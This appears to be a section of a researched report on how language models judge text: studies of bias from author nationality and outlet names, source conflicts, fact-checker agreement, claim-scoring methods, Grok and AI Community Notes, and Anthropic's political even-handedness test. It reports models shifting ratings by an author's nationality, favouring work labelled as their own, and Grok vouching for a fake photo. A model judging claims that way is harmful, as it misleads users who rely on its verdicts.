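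Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. Across all topics, agreement fell most for DeepSeek, a Chinese model, by 6.2 percentage points. On the three geopolitical topics (Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza), it fell by 24.4 points for DeepSeek, 14.2 for Grok 2 and 2.6 for o3-mini. Mistral's 4.5-point drop was not statistically significant.

The effect also varied by topic. DeepSeek's agreement fell by 23.2 points on Ukraine but rose by 1.2 on Gaza, so its average fall of 24.4 points implies a fall of about 51 points on Taiwan. The University of Zurich's press release, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, gives a fall of "up to 75 percent" on such topics, which may be a relative figure or cover only some of the statements. There was no visible effect on environmental topics. Attributing statements to an unspecified language model changed average agreement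 by less than one point in every model.

The models' explanations suggest a reason for the largest changes. DeepSeek rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 0.85 when it was attributed to "a person" and 0 when it was attributed to "a person from China," explaining that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. Grok 2 rated a statement in favor of universal public health care 0.95 when it was attributed to "a person" and 0 when it was attributed to "a person from the USA," because the proposal did not match the American system. Germani and Spitale conclude that the models were checking whether a statement fit the views they associate with the author's country, rather than simply being hostile to Chinese authors. The prompt may have encouraged this by asking for "agreement" without explaining why the author's nationality was relevant, since a model could take its inclusion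 as a hint that it mattered.

### Other questions and newer models

Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, asked four models to score their approval of two international policies from 0 to 100. One was a shared digital customs platform and the other a shared system for reporting cyber incidents. Only the stated backer changed:

| Model | United States | European Union | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
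| GPT-5 | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek, asked to justify its score | 74.8 | 74.5 | 61.5 | 47.8 |

DeepSeek gave lower scores to policies backed by China and Russia only when it had to justify its score. Germani and Spitale's prompt always asked for an explanation, which may partly explain why DeepSeek showed the largest effect in their study. But asking for a justification raised Gemini's score for China-backed policies from 49.9 to 69.2, so it doesn't consistently increase or reduce the effect. Chupilkin's experiment was small, with ten runs for each combination of policy and backer. A country's support can also be relevant to a policy's merits, since partners in a cyber-incident system would share sensitive data. Chupilkin accepts this, but objects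 that the models take such considerations into account without being asked and without disclosing how much weight they give them.

A test from November 2026 found much smaller average effects. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to grade the writing in four of his unpublished texts from 0 to 10. He changed only the filename, such as from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_Chen," and repeated each combination 152 times. The name Chen lowered the average grade by 0.05 points with Claude and Gemini and did not change it with GPT. Compared with Sergey's name or no name, filenames that credited an AI model lowered grades by 0.09 points with GPT and 0.20 with Gemini but raised them by 0.12 with Claude.

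Some effects on single texts were larger. Gemini graded an exam answer 0.24 points higher under Chen's name than under Sergey's, but it graded a book excerpt 0.35 points lower under Chen's name. The largest effect came from changing the filename, which shifted Claude's average grade for one text by 0.85 points, or 44 percent of the gap between the texts it rated highest and lowest.

Popov's averages don't show that newer models have lost the bias that Germani and Spitale found. His texts were not about geopolitics, a surname is a weaker cue than a stated nationality, and he asked about writing quality instead of agreement. Rerunning Germani and Spitale's prompts on current models would be a better test.

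The evidence is also mixed on whether models favor work labeled as their own. Popov found no consistent preference for files that carried the judge's own name. But in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges scored the same selections 0.29 to 0.57 points higher when they were labeled as the judge's own. The actual source of the selections had no significant effect.

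### An outlet's name on the page

Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, studied news outlets directly, using vision-language models, which can read images as well as text. They made screenshots of six neutral articles on subjects such as infrastructure and transport, and put the names of eight outlets at the top. The models had to answer yes or no to the question "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" Liao and Cao recorded the log-odds of a yes, $c$, which convert to a probability by

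$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c}}$$

In the main model, the small open Qwen2.5-VL 7B, average log-odds ran from 6.32 (a probability of 99.8 percent) for the New York Times to −4.59 (1 percent) for the National Enquirer, an American tabloid. The outlets' order had a rank correlation of 0.88 with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, though with only eight outlets the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 1.00. Logos without the outlet's name in readable text produced a similar order.

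Liao and Cao describe the brand as a stored prior, an expectation about an outlet's reliability that the model acquired in training and retrieves when the name appears. To locate this in the network, they copied the model's internal state while it processed one outlet's screenshot into its run on another's. Copying from the early layers barely changed the verdict. From layer 19 of 28 onward, the verdict began to follow the outlet whose state was copied, which is good evidence that the model was using the brand at that stage.

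They then wrote two versions of each article with the same facts. One cited named people and public records, while the other used anonymous sources and sensational language. Converted to probabilities, the model's average answers were:

| | Well-sourced version | Poorly sourced version |
|---|---|---|
| Four reputable outlets | 99% | 83% |
| Four tabloids | 27% | 1% |

Liao and Cao measured the brand's influence as 1.8 times that of the sourcing. The model could detect the difference in sourcing, because when they asked whether the article cited specific named sources, its answers depended almost entirely on the text rather than the brand. They conclude that the model gives more weight to the outlet than to the evidence.

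But the model was asked whether the news source was credible, not the article. An outlet with a long record of accuracy can remain credible after one badly sourced article, so a careful human might also give the name more weight. The result would more clearly be an error if the model had answered the same way about the article. Telling the model to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the brand's advantage by 89 percent, so the wording of the task evidently matters a lot.

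The study is also limited to seven open models with at most 14 billion parameters, and the brand outweighed the sourcing in five of them. The reputable outlets appeared in a broadsheet layout and the tabloids in a tabloid one, so page design may explain some of the gap, although layout had little influence on the main model in a separate test. The model's stored expectations were also wrong in places. It rated the Daily Mail as slightly more trustworthy than the Daily Mirror, while Media Bias/Fact Check ranks the Mirror higher.

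Khan and colleagues found that source names also influenced models choosing between real articles. For each of 3,855 news events, they gave each model one article from a left-leaning outlet, one from a centrist outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet, and asked it to pick one. Most of the larger models favored left-leaning and centrist outlets more when they could see the outlets' names. When the researchers swapped the names, the choices shifted too, and models picked articles from right-leaning outlets more often under a left-leaning or centrist name. Telling the models not to favor any source had little effect and sometimes made the preference stronger. This instruction may have worked less well than Liao and Cao's because it didn't tell the models what to use instead of the source.

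### Sources that contradict each other

A model may also have to choose between two sources that conflict. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models on 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and organizations, such as two different birth dates for the same person. The sources were invented too, so the models' training data could not include their reputations. The study measured how far each model's answer shifted when the two facts came with sources.

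Overall, the models chose claims from government agencies over those from newspapers, and chose both over claims from private individuals and social media users. This is a reasonable default when nothing else separates two claims, but Schuster and colleagues point out that no ranking is right in every context, since special interests can capture institutions.

Repetition easily overturned the preference. When a social media user's version appeared twice, all 13 models moved toward it and away from the government's, by about 30 percentage points on average. Two different users giving the same version in separate tables moved the models by 34 points, but listing both users above a single table moved them by only 6. The models therefore responded mostly to how often the text appeared, and hardly to how many users backed it. In one small model, extra training combined with an instruction to consider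 credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79 percent. These results come from multiple-choice questions without step-by-step reasoning, so models that reason first could behave differently.

### When a source cue is evidence

Using a source cue is an error only if the source has no bearing on the question. Bayes' rule makes the distinction precise. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that a claim is true and $R$ the fact that a certain outlet reports it. Then

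$$\frac{P(H \mid R)}{P(\text{not } H \mid R)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(R \mid H)}{P(R \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the report supports the claim, and it depends on the outlet's track record. Suppose the claim is that a town's water plant failed a safety inspection, and the claim's probability before any report is 20 percent, or odds of 0.25. A careful outlet would report such a failure 60 percent of the time if it had happened and 3 percent of the time if it had not, a ratio of 20. A careless outlet would report it 60 percent of the time if it had happened and 40 percent of the time if it had not, a ratio of 1.5. Suppose also that the official inspection record later turns up, and that such a record is 100 times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false.

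| | Careful outlet | Careless outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of the report | 20 | 1.5 |
| Probability after the report | 83% | 27% |
| Probability after the report and the record | 99.8% | 97% |

A model that gives 83 percent in one case and 27 percent in the other is using the source correctly, even if the two reports are identical. The source's track record matters much less once there is direct evidence. A second copy of the same report from the same outlet adds almost nothing, because its likelihood ratio is close to 1. By this standard, it was reasonable for Schuster and colleagues' models to prefer some sources when they had no other information, but wrong for them to reverse that preference because of repetition.

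Ratings of the text itself, however, should not depend on the source. If a model scores an article's argument 7 out of 10 under the careful outlet's name and 5 under the careless outlet's, at least one score must be wrong, because the argument is the same. This also applies to ratings of slanted wording. The Taiwan ratings have this problem too, since they changed with the author's nationality, which has no bearing on whether the position is right.

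A model that can't tell whether an article is slanted might match expert labels more often by guessing from the outlet's reputation. But its ratings would then partly reflect that reputation, and they would be least useful for finding slanted articles in respected newspapers.

Slant by omission is a harder case, because an outlet's record may hint at facts that the text leaves out. It would be better to give the model those facts. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, found that models acting as shopping assistants preferred some retailers' products even when another retailer's met the same requirements. When listings left out the price, the models assumed that a favored retailer would be cheap. Adding the same price to both products made all five models tested choose the favored retailer less often, by 3 to 28 percentage points. For news, the equivalent would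 be to give the model other outlets' reports of the same event.

### Hiding the source and showing it

A model that rates an article's content, such as its argument or wording, should not be shown the source. It needs the source to rate a publisher's credibility or how likely an unverified claim is to be true. If both kinds of rating matter, the model should rate the text with and without the source, and users should get both results. The University of Zurich release also recommends asking the same question both ways. If an article scores 6 without the outlet's name and 8 with it, the name added two points, and users who saw only the 8 would not know that.

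The release also suggests checking the result with a second model, but this is a weaker safeguard because models often share the same bias. All four of Germani and Spitale's models lowered their agreement with statements credited to a person from China. Song and colleagues looked at 12 websites that appeared often in search results and found only two that one model preferred and another avoided.

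Hiding the source is not always enough either. When Song and colleagues removed web addresses and source names from search results, the models' preferences weakened but did not disappear. Some of what remained may reflect real differences between the items, but a model might also recognize a source from its style. News articles contain many clues to their source, such as the phrase "as we reported" and the names of regular columnists. Researchers can test whether a model recognizes sources by asking it which outlet published each anonymous article and counting how often it is right.

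Large effects in opposite directions can offset each other in an average, as they did in Gemini's grades for files under Chen's name, so users should also check how much each text's rating changes.

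## Checking single claims: professional fact-checkers and language models

Raters can compare a single claim with evidence, so they should agree more easily on claims than on whole outlets. Professional fact-checkers mostly agree on whether a claim is true or false, but they agree less on how false it is, and they seldom check the same claims. Language models also disagree mostly about claims that are partly true or overstated.

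### How often fact-checkers agree

*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) found that PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker overlapped on only about one statement in ten. They agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in the middle of the scale, such as those rated Half True or Mostly False. A draft of the paper reported a kappa of 0.52, according to the abstract quoted in a 2017 Marginal Revolution blog post, *Checking how fact-checkers check?*

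PolitiFact's six ratings do not correspond exactly to the four-Pinocchio scale, so researchers must decide which ratings to treat as equivalent, and kappa depends on that decision. Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, called assigning a rating "an editorial, not a scientific, method."

Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, studied four organizations, but two of them had published too few articles for a close comparison. The other two, PolitiFact and the fact-checking site Snopes, published more than 22,000 fact-checks between January 2016 and August 2022. Of Snopes's 11,639 claims, only 749 (6.4 percent) had a match at PolitiFact. The two gave identical ratings to 521 of these, or 70 percent. Lee and colleagues then read the other 228 cases to find out why the ratings differed:

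| Reason for the difference | Claims |
|---|---|
| Different rating scales | 98 |
| Different focus | 59 |
| Similar but not identical claims | 57 |
| Other, mostly timing | 14 |

Snopes and PolitiFact differed in focus when they checked a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21 percent pay raise. Both found that salaries had not changed since 2009. Snopes rated the claim False, while PolitiFact chose Mostly False because lawmakers' office budgets had gone up.

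After setting aside all the differences they could explain, Lee and colleagues found only one real contradiction between PolitiFact and Snopes. It arose because PolitiFact took "anyone" to mean "any American," according to *Fact checkers tend to agree on validity of news* (2023), a university press release. This is good evidence that the two organizations rarely contradict each other on the facts. But testing a model against published ratings doesn't set aside the explainable differences. A model that reproduced every PolitiFact rating would still match Snopes on only about 70 percent of the shared claims, or 75 percent without the 57 pairs that were not really the same claim.

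Overlap can be much higher for a single prominent politician. In *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023) found that a Washington Post database included 77 percent of 513 statements from Donald Trump's first term that PolitiFact had rated Half True or worse. But the Post had tried to record every false or misleading claim Trump made, and its database held more than 30,000. Of 100 randomly chosen PolitiFact checks of Trump, Snopes had covered only eight and FactCheck.org 21.

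For the 109 statements with a severity rating from both PolitiFact and the Post, the ratings correlated at only 0.45. The two nearly always agreed on PolitiFact's worst category, Pants on Fire, but Half True statements received anything from two to four Pinocchios, seemingly at random. The Post gave four Pinocchios to Trump's statement that he had won awards for environmental protection, but PolitiFact rated it Half True because he had once received an award for donating land.

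The correlation is probably lower than it would be for a full range of claims, because the database left out true statements and those rated one Pinocchio. The same omission makes agreement on true versus false look better, since the Post considered every statement in the database false or misleading. A fairer test used the 64 Trump statements that PolitiFact had rated True or Mostly True. Only one of them was in the Post's database, although the Post may never have checked some of the others.

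Fact-checkers also mostly choose claims they suspect are false. Lee and colleagues found that 11 percent of PolitiFact's articles and 29 percent of Snopes's rated a claim True or Mostly True. Wack and Warren (2026) calculated in *Fact-check?* that only 8 percent of about 116,000 verdicts from 39 organizations were "true." A model that called every claim false would match most of these verdicts, so high agreement with a fact-checking archive may be weak evidence that a model is reliable.

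### From a text to a score

Most automatic systems for checking longer texts follow a method that Min and colleagues popularized in 2023 with FActScore, which breaks biographies into "atomic facts" and checks each one against outside evidence. SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator that Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, looks for the evidence with a search engine. The method has four steps:

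1. Split the text into claims, and rewrite each one so that it makes sense by itself.
2. Retrieve evidence for each claim.
3. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim.
4. Combine the verdicts into a score, usually the share of claims that are supported.

Take this invented paragraph: "The Harlow Bridge opened in 1932 and cost $4 million. Its engineer, Anna Reyes, had earlier designed two bridges in Ohio. It closed in 2019 because of cracks that inspectors had missed for a decade." Suppose the records show that the bridge cost $6 million and contain nothing about what inspectors missed, but confirm everything else. The paragraph's score then depends on how the system splits it:

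| Claims checked | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole paragraph | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| Three sentences | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| Seven facts (opening date, cost, engineer, earlier bridges, closing date, cause, missed cracks) | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| The same seven, plus "Anna Reyes was an engineer," "Reyes designed bridges" and "The bridge had cracks" | 8 of 10 | 80% |

Every row uses the same paragraph and evidence. Splitting the paragraph more finely raises the score here because it adds claims that are almost certain to be true if the others are. We can therefore compare two systems only if they split texts in the same way.

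The first step can also introduce errors. "It closed in 2019" is useless as a search query until the system replaces "it" with the bridge's name, and a search for Anna Reyes may turn up another engineer with that name. Splitting can hide a false connection between true claims. Suppose the bridge did have cracks but closed because the city ran out of money. A system that checks "The bridge closed in 2019" and "The bridge had cracks" will find both true and miss the false claim about the cause. The method also cannot detect slant by omission, as in the German newspaper's report on the ARD poll.

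The main difficulty in the second and third steps is deciding what to do when a search finds nothing. *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023) gives two examples of a model that writes its own Google queries. In the first, the model checked Trump's statement that Ted Cruz was mathematically out of the 2016 Republican race. It looked up the delegate count and correctly rated the statement mostly true. In the second, it checked a claim that Trump's driver "did burnouts" at a car race. The search results described a lap in the presidential limousine but didn't mention burnouts, and the model correctly concluded that it had no evidence for the claim.

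A lack of evidence counts against a claim only if someone would probably have reported the event. Reporters at a televised race would likely have mentioned a limousine doing burnouts, but few people would have written about what bridge inspectors overlooked. If the system leaves out the claim about the inspectors instead of counting it as unsupported, the score rises from 71 percent (5 of 7 facts) to 83 percent (5 of 6).

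The fourth step can use an average or a stricter rule. If $s_i$ is 1 for a supported claim and 0 for an unsupported one, the two options are

$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i \qquad\qquad \text{strict} = \min(s_1, \dots, s_n)$$

The average gives credit for every correct claim, while the strict rule fails the whole text for a single error. The average suits a reader who wants to know how much of a biography to believe, and the strict rule suits an editor deciding whether to print it as it stands. Neither penalizes a text for saying very little, so a single safe sentence can get a perfect score.

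### What "superhuman" meant for SAFE

SAFE's developers compared its verdicts with those of crowd workers, then judged a small set of the disagreements themselves and sided with SAFE in most of them. This is evidence that SAFE did better than those crowd workers on the claims where the two disagreed, which is a narrower finding than the "superhuman" performance the developers described.

Judging only the disagreements reveals little about overall accuracy. In an invented example, a model and a group of crowd workers agree on 80 of 100 claims, and an expert sides with the model on 14 of the other 20 and with the workers on six. The model is right in 70 percent of the disagreements, but it gets only eight more claims right than the workers do. Its overall accuracy is 94 percent if all the shared verdicts are right and 74 percent if 20 of them are wrong. The expert cannot tell which is the case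 without checking the shared verdicts, and shared errors are likely when a claim sounds plausible and the evidence is hard to find.

Whether a system is "superhuman" also depends on which humans it is compared with. Crowd workers are usually not trained fact-checkers, while at a professional organization such as PolitiFact, several editors review each verdict. To show that a system outperforms professionals, researchers would have to test both on the same claims and also have an expert review a sample of the claims on which they agree.

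### Where judges draw the line

Newer models still disagree about how strictly to read a claim. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, collected 11,943 claims from Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, each citing a YouTube video as evidence. Three newer models, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2, judged whether the video's transcript, title and description supported the claim. The share of unsupported claims ranged from 3.7 to 18.7 percent, depending on the judge. Most of these claims added details that were not in the video, such as an exact percentage, or overstated what it said, rather than contradicting it.

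All three judges agreed on 87.7 percent of claims, but most claims were supported, so the judges would often have agreed by chance. The reported share of flagged claims ranged from 3.7 to 18.7 percent, though the two ends may come from different subjects, since the audit covered medical, economic and general questions. If two judges flagged those shares of the same set of claims, they could agree on at most 85 percent of them, and kappa could be no higher than 0.29. Judges can therefore seem to agree closely even when one reports five times as many errors as the other.

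Human checks did not settle which judge was right. Two annotators who labeled the same 49 claims agreed on 88 percent of them. One of them labeled 102 claims in total and accepted 12 that GPT-5.2 had flagged, which Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello attribute to GPT-5.2's stricter standard for overstatement. GPT-5.2's accuracy was 82 percent when measured against this annotator and 94 percent against the other, who labeled 101 different claims. Its measured accuracy therefore depended a good deal on the annotator and the claims. The judges also received only text, so they could count a claim as unsupported if it was based on something shown but not spoken in a video.

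A claim can also be true even if the cited video does not support it. The audit measured whether the citations were good evidence, so its figures are not rates of false claims.

Human labels can also be too lenient. People who check a summary of an article are usually supposed to reject it if any sentence lacks support in the original. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that people instead accept a summary when most of it is right. They had five small open models judge each sentence separately in four collections of summaries. They then combined the verdicts in two ways, by averaging them and by applying the strict rule that one unsupported sentence fails the summary, and compared each result with the human label for the whole summary. Averaging matched the human labels better for all five models in two collections, and for three of the five in the other two. In the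 biggest collection, the largest model, Qwen3 32B, had a correlation with human labels of 0.47 under averaging and 0.39 under the strict rule.

Errors by the models could produce the same pattern. If a model misjudges 10 percent of sentences, it will wrongly flag at least one sentence in 27 percent of flawless three-sentence summaries and 57 percent of flawless eight-sentence ones. Under the strict rule, one such error fails the whole summary, but it changes an average only a little. Zhang and colleagues therefore had a person label 492 sentences without seeing the models' verdicts. The models' error rates ranged from about 10 to 29 percent, which the team calculated was low enough for the comparison to be valid.

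The more direct evidence comes from summaries that people had called faithful but in which all five models flagged a sentence. An annotator reviewed 78 of the flagged sentences and found that 61 (78 percent) were unsupported. The annotator saw only flagged sentences, which may have encouraged agreement with the models. But even if the true figure is somewhat lower, many of the human labels were wrong under the labelers' own rule.

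This matters when developers choose a judge by how well it agrees with people. A judge that misses one bad sentence in an otherwise good summary can match the human labels better than one that catches it. The philosophy paper *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* argues more generally that developers can't confirm that an AI system identifies misinformation reliably unless they already know which claims are misinformation. For summaries, a person can avoid this problem by comparing each sentence with the original article, but claims about politics or current events often have no such reference text.

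Better evidence can help with political claims. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports on a test of mainstream commercial chatbots and describes a curated evidence database as the most promising addition. Most of the claims predated the test, so the chatbots may do worse on breaking news, for which less evidence is available.

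### Grok as a fact-checker on X

Users of the social network X often reply to a post by asking the site's chatbot, Grok, "is this true?" *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) covers about 1.67 million English-language requests to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, for fact-checks between February and September 2025. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's verdicts matched those of human fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time, and Perplexity's matched 57.7 percent. The fact-checkers agreed with each other 64 percent of the time.

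The versions of Grok that developers can access directly did better than the bot on X, and the gap between them and the fact-checkers was not statistically significant. A September 2026 version of the study used 188 posts, according to Wack and Warren. In that version, Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3 percent of the time. With 188 posts, the margin of error is about seven points either way, so the 1.4-point gap may not be real. Grok 3 dates from early 2025, and its successors may do better.

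These human figures are much lower than the near-total agreement between Snopes and PolitiFact on the facts. The fact-checkers in the X study rated whatever posts users had asked about, while Snopes and PolitiFact choose claims they can check and publish only after research and editing. The comparison between Snopes and PolitiFact also set aside disagreements that had an explanation. The lower figures are probably the more realistic standard for messy social media posts.

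Grok and Perplexity gave the same verdict on 52.6 percent of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6 percent, one rated the post true and the other false. They differed less sharply on the remaining third, for instance because only one gave a firm verdict.

Wack and Warren found much more agreement in a sample from January and February 2026. A Perplexity model agreed with 84 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 percent of its "false" ones. But these figures leave out posts on which Grok's verdict was mixed or Perplexity's was inconclusive. Agreement in Renault and colleagues' results rises to 79 percent if they are limited to posts on which the two bots either agreed or flatly contradicted each other. Most of the apparent improvement could therefore come from leaving out the uncertain cases.

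People sometimes disagree about what verdict Grok's replies give. Wack and Warren had two people sort 100 replies into true, false, mixed and declined, and the two agreed on 84 percent. When both chose either true or false, they agreed on 99 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5, which sorted the full set of replies for the study, agreed with each person on 74 percent and chose "mixed" more often than they did.

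Grok called 51 percent of the posts true, counting only those on which it gave a true or false verdict. The posts that people ask about are therefore very different from the mostly false claims in fact-checkers' archives. The mix of true and false claims affects how far users can trust a "false" verdict, as it does with the verdicts on news homepages. Suppose a model catches 90 percent of false claims and wrongly rejects 20 percent of true ones. In an archive where 8 percent of claims are true and the rest are false, 98 percent of its "false" verdicts would be correct. On posts like those in Wack and Warren's sample, only 81 percent would be. The 81 percent figure assumes that Grok's own verdicts are correct, but using Perplexity's instead gives nearly the same share of true posts.

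Only 30 percent of Grok's answers included a link or named a source that users could check. Another 60 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 10 percent offered no evidence.

Language models have made conspicuous errors when checking pictures and breaking news. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting answers about wartime posts, according to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025). One fake from that time, an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, drew more than 6.8 million views. In September 2026, Grok repeatedly called an altered photograph of a White House dinner for Xi Jinping authentic. ChatGPT and Gemini rejected the same photograph, and Microsoft's Copilot found the evidence insufficient, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real*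 (2026). News reports focus on striking failures, so they can't show how common such errors are.

Published fact-checks can help models, but they do not guarantee a correct answer. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), on the war that began in February 2026, describes cases in which Grok was right because it cited professional fact-checkers. That agreement shows that Grok can find professionals' work, but not that it could have checked the claims alone. The British charity Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about false claims before and after publishing its checks, and some answers contained misinformation both times.

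### AI-written Community Notes

X's Community Notes program lets users add corrections and context to posts. Other contributors rate each note, and X displays it only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since 2025, X has also let AI systems check posts and write notes, but human ratings still determine which notes appear.

Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* reported that AI writers produced about 11 percent of the Community Notes on X that raters found helpful in December 2025 and about 18 percent in early January. By May 2026, eight AI accounts were writing half of all visible notes, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. If several of these accounts use the same model, they may make the same mistakes.

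Raters seem to like the AI notes. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), which covers September 2025 to March 2026, found that 18 percent of AI notes earned the "helpful" status needed for display, more than double the rate for human notes. It put the success rate among fully reviewed notes at 89 percent for AI and 69 percent for humans. Columbia Journalism Review found no clear difference in quality between AI and human notes and noted that results varied widely between AI developers.

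R Street's comparison may favor AI because X lets AI writers write only about posts for which users have already requested a note, and such posts may be easier to correct. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, avoided this problem by comparing AI and human notes on the same posts. Over three months, their system wrote 1,614 notes, and people wrote 1,332 about the same posts. On average, raters on the left, right and center all judged the AI notes more favorably.

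The AI notes typically arrived later and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes, according to the project page for *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. X's scoring system penalizes notes with few ratings, so Li and Bakker also compared the two groups at equal exposure, and the AI notes still did better.

These results measure helpfulness, not accuracy. Raters could find a clear, polite note with several links helpful without ever opening the links. To find out whether AI notes are more accurate, professional fact-checkers would have to check a random sample of AI and human notes without knowing who wrote them.

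Community Notes and Grok's replies also serve different purposes. Grok answered in about a minute, while the median displayed note in Wack and Warren's sample appeared more than seven hours after the first question to Grok. Only 3.3 percent of the posts in the sample had a displayed note at the time of the study's check. Grok can also confirm that a post is accurate, whereas X never displays notes that do so, even though contributors wrote 2,981 of them for posts in the sample.

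When Grok's verdict and a displayed note seem to conflict, both may be right, because a post can be accurate in its central claim and still mislead. Of the displayed notes on posts that Grok had rated true, 37 percent added context or corrected a detail without disputing the main claim.

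## Models grading other models for political slant

Chatbot developers want to know whether their models' answers to political questions lean to one side. Fact-checking can't settle this, because an answer can be slanted without containing a false statement. In autumn 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a test in which a language model grades the political answers of other models. Each company used one of its own models as the main judge.

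### Anthropic's paired prompts

For Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), researchers gave six models pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing sides, such as Democratic and Republican health care policy. They took 150 topics from American politics and used nine types of task, including persuasive essays, funny stories and evaluations of evidence, for a total of 1,350 pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded the answers on three criteria:

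- even-handedness: whether both sides got equally helpful answers, with similar depth and strength of evidence
- opposing perspectives: whether an answer acknowledged counterarguments
- refusals: whether the model declined the request

To grade even-handedness, the judge read both answers and had three options: the first is better, the second is better, or both are similarly helpful. A pair passed if the judge gave the third option a probability of at least 0.5, according to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the documentation published with the code.

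| Model | Pairs judged even-handed | Tested with a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | no |
| Grok 4 | 96% | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | no |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | yes |

Anthropic considers the first four about equally even-handed. Claude ran with a system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts) that called for balanced information and no unsolicited political opinions, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Anthropic has found that such instructions can change even-handedness appreciably, so GPT-5 might have scored differently with the instructions that ChatGPT users get.

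The scores don't show which side a model favored. Llama 4 failed on 34 percent of pairs, and its score would be the same if, in those pairs, it had always written the better answer for liberals, always for conservatives, or for each side half the time. Only the first two would be a political slant. Anyone who reruns the test could report which side was favored, using the judge's choices between the two answers. Anthropic's documentation doesn't mention showing the judge each pair in both orders, which would guard against the preference that Norman and colleagues found in other judges for answers in a particular place in the order.

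Equal treatment can conflict with accuracy. Some of the prompts are requests for research that supports a position. If most of the research points one way, an accurate model will give stronger evidence for one side than the other, and a judge that checks for similar strength of evidence may fail the pair of responses. The same judge could pass a model that exaggerated the evidence for the weaker side.

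The score for opposing perspectives is harder to interpret. The judge rated each answer from 1, for a direct and confident argument, to 5, for one so hedged that its position is hard to make out, and Anthropic counted the answers rated 4 or 5. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest share, at 46 percent, followed by Sonnet 4.5 at 35, Grok 4 at 34 and Llama 4 at 31. Anthropic presents a high share as a strength, but people who ask for a persuasive essay may not want one full of counterarguments. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9 percent of requests, while the two Claude models refused 3 to 5 percent and Grok 4 almost none.

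### How closely the judges agreed

To check Claude Sonnet 4.5's grades, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 grade a smaller sample, based on 250 prompts. On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Opus 4.1 on 94 percent of pairs and with GPT-5 on 92 percent. Human graders in what Anthropic calls a similar evaluation agreed on 85 percent. Anthropic concludes that the models were substantially more consistent than people.

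These percentages are less impressive than they look because nearly nine in ten pairs passed. Two judges who each passed 90 percent of pairs at random would agree on 82 percent of them. The documentation also gives kappa, which subtracts chance agreement, for the pairs of models but not for the human graders. The last two columns below show what kappa would be if both graders passed 90 percent of pairs or half of them:

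| Graders | Agreement | Reported kappa | Kappa if 90% pass | Kappa if 50% pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 | 94% | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 | 92% | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Human graders | 85% | none | 0.17 | 0.70 |

The reported kappa for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 is almost exactly what a pass rate of 90 percent would produce. At that rate, out of every 100 pairs, both judges would pass 86, both would fail six, and they would disagree on eight. A test for slant is meant to find the pairs that fail, and the judges would agree on only six of the 14 that at least one of them failed.

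Anthropic acknowledges that the categories are unbalanced and considers human agreement a better benchmark than the percentages or kappas alone. But the comparison is valid only if people graded a similar mix of pairs. If only half the pairs they saw were even-handed, their 85 percent agreement would be better, after correcting for chance, than the 92 percent between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

Anthropic reports how often models agreed with each other and how often people agreed with each other, but not the more useful figure of how often the judge, Sonnet 4.5, agreed with people.

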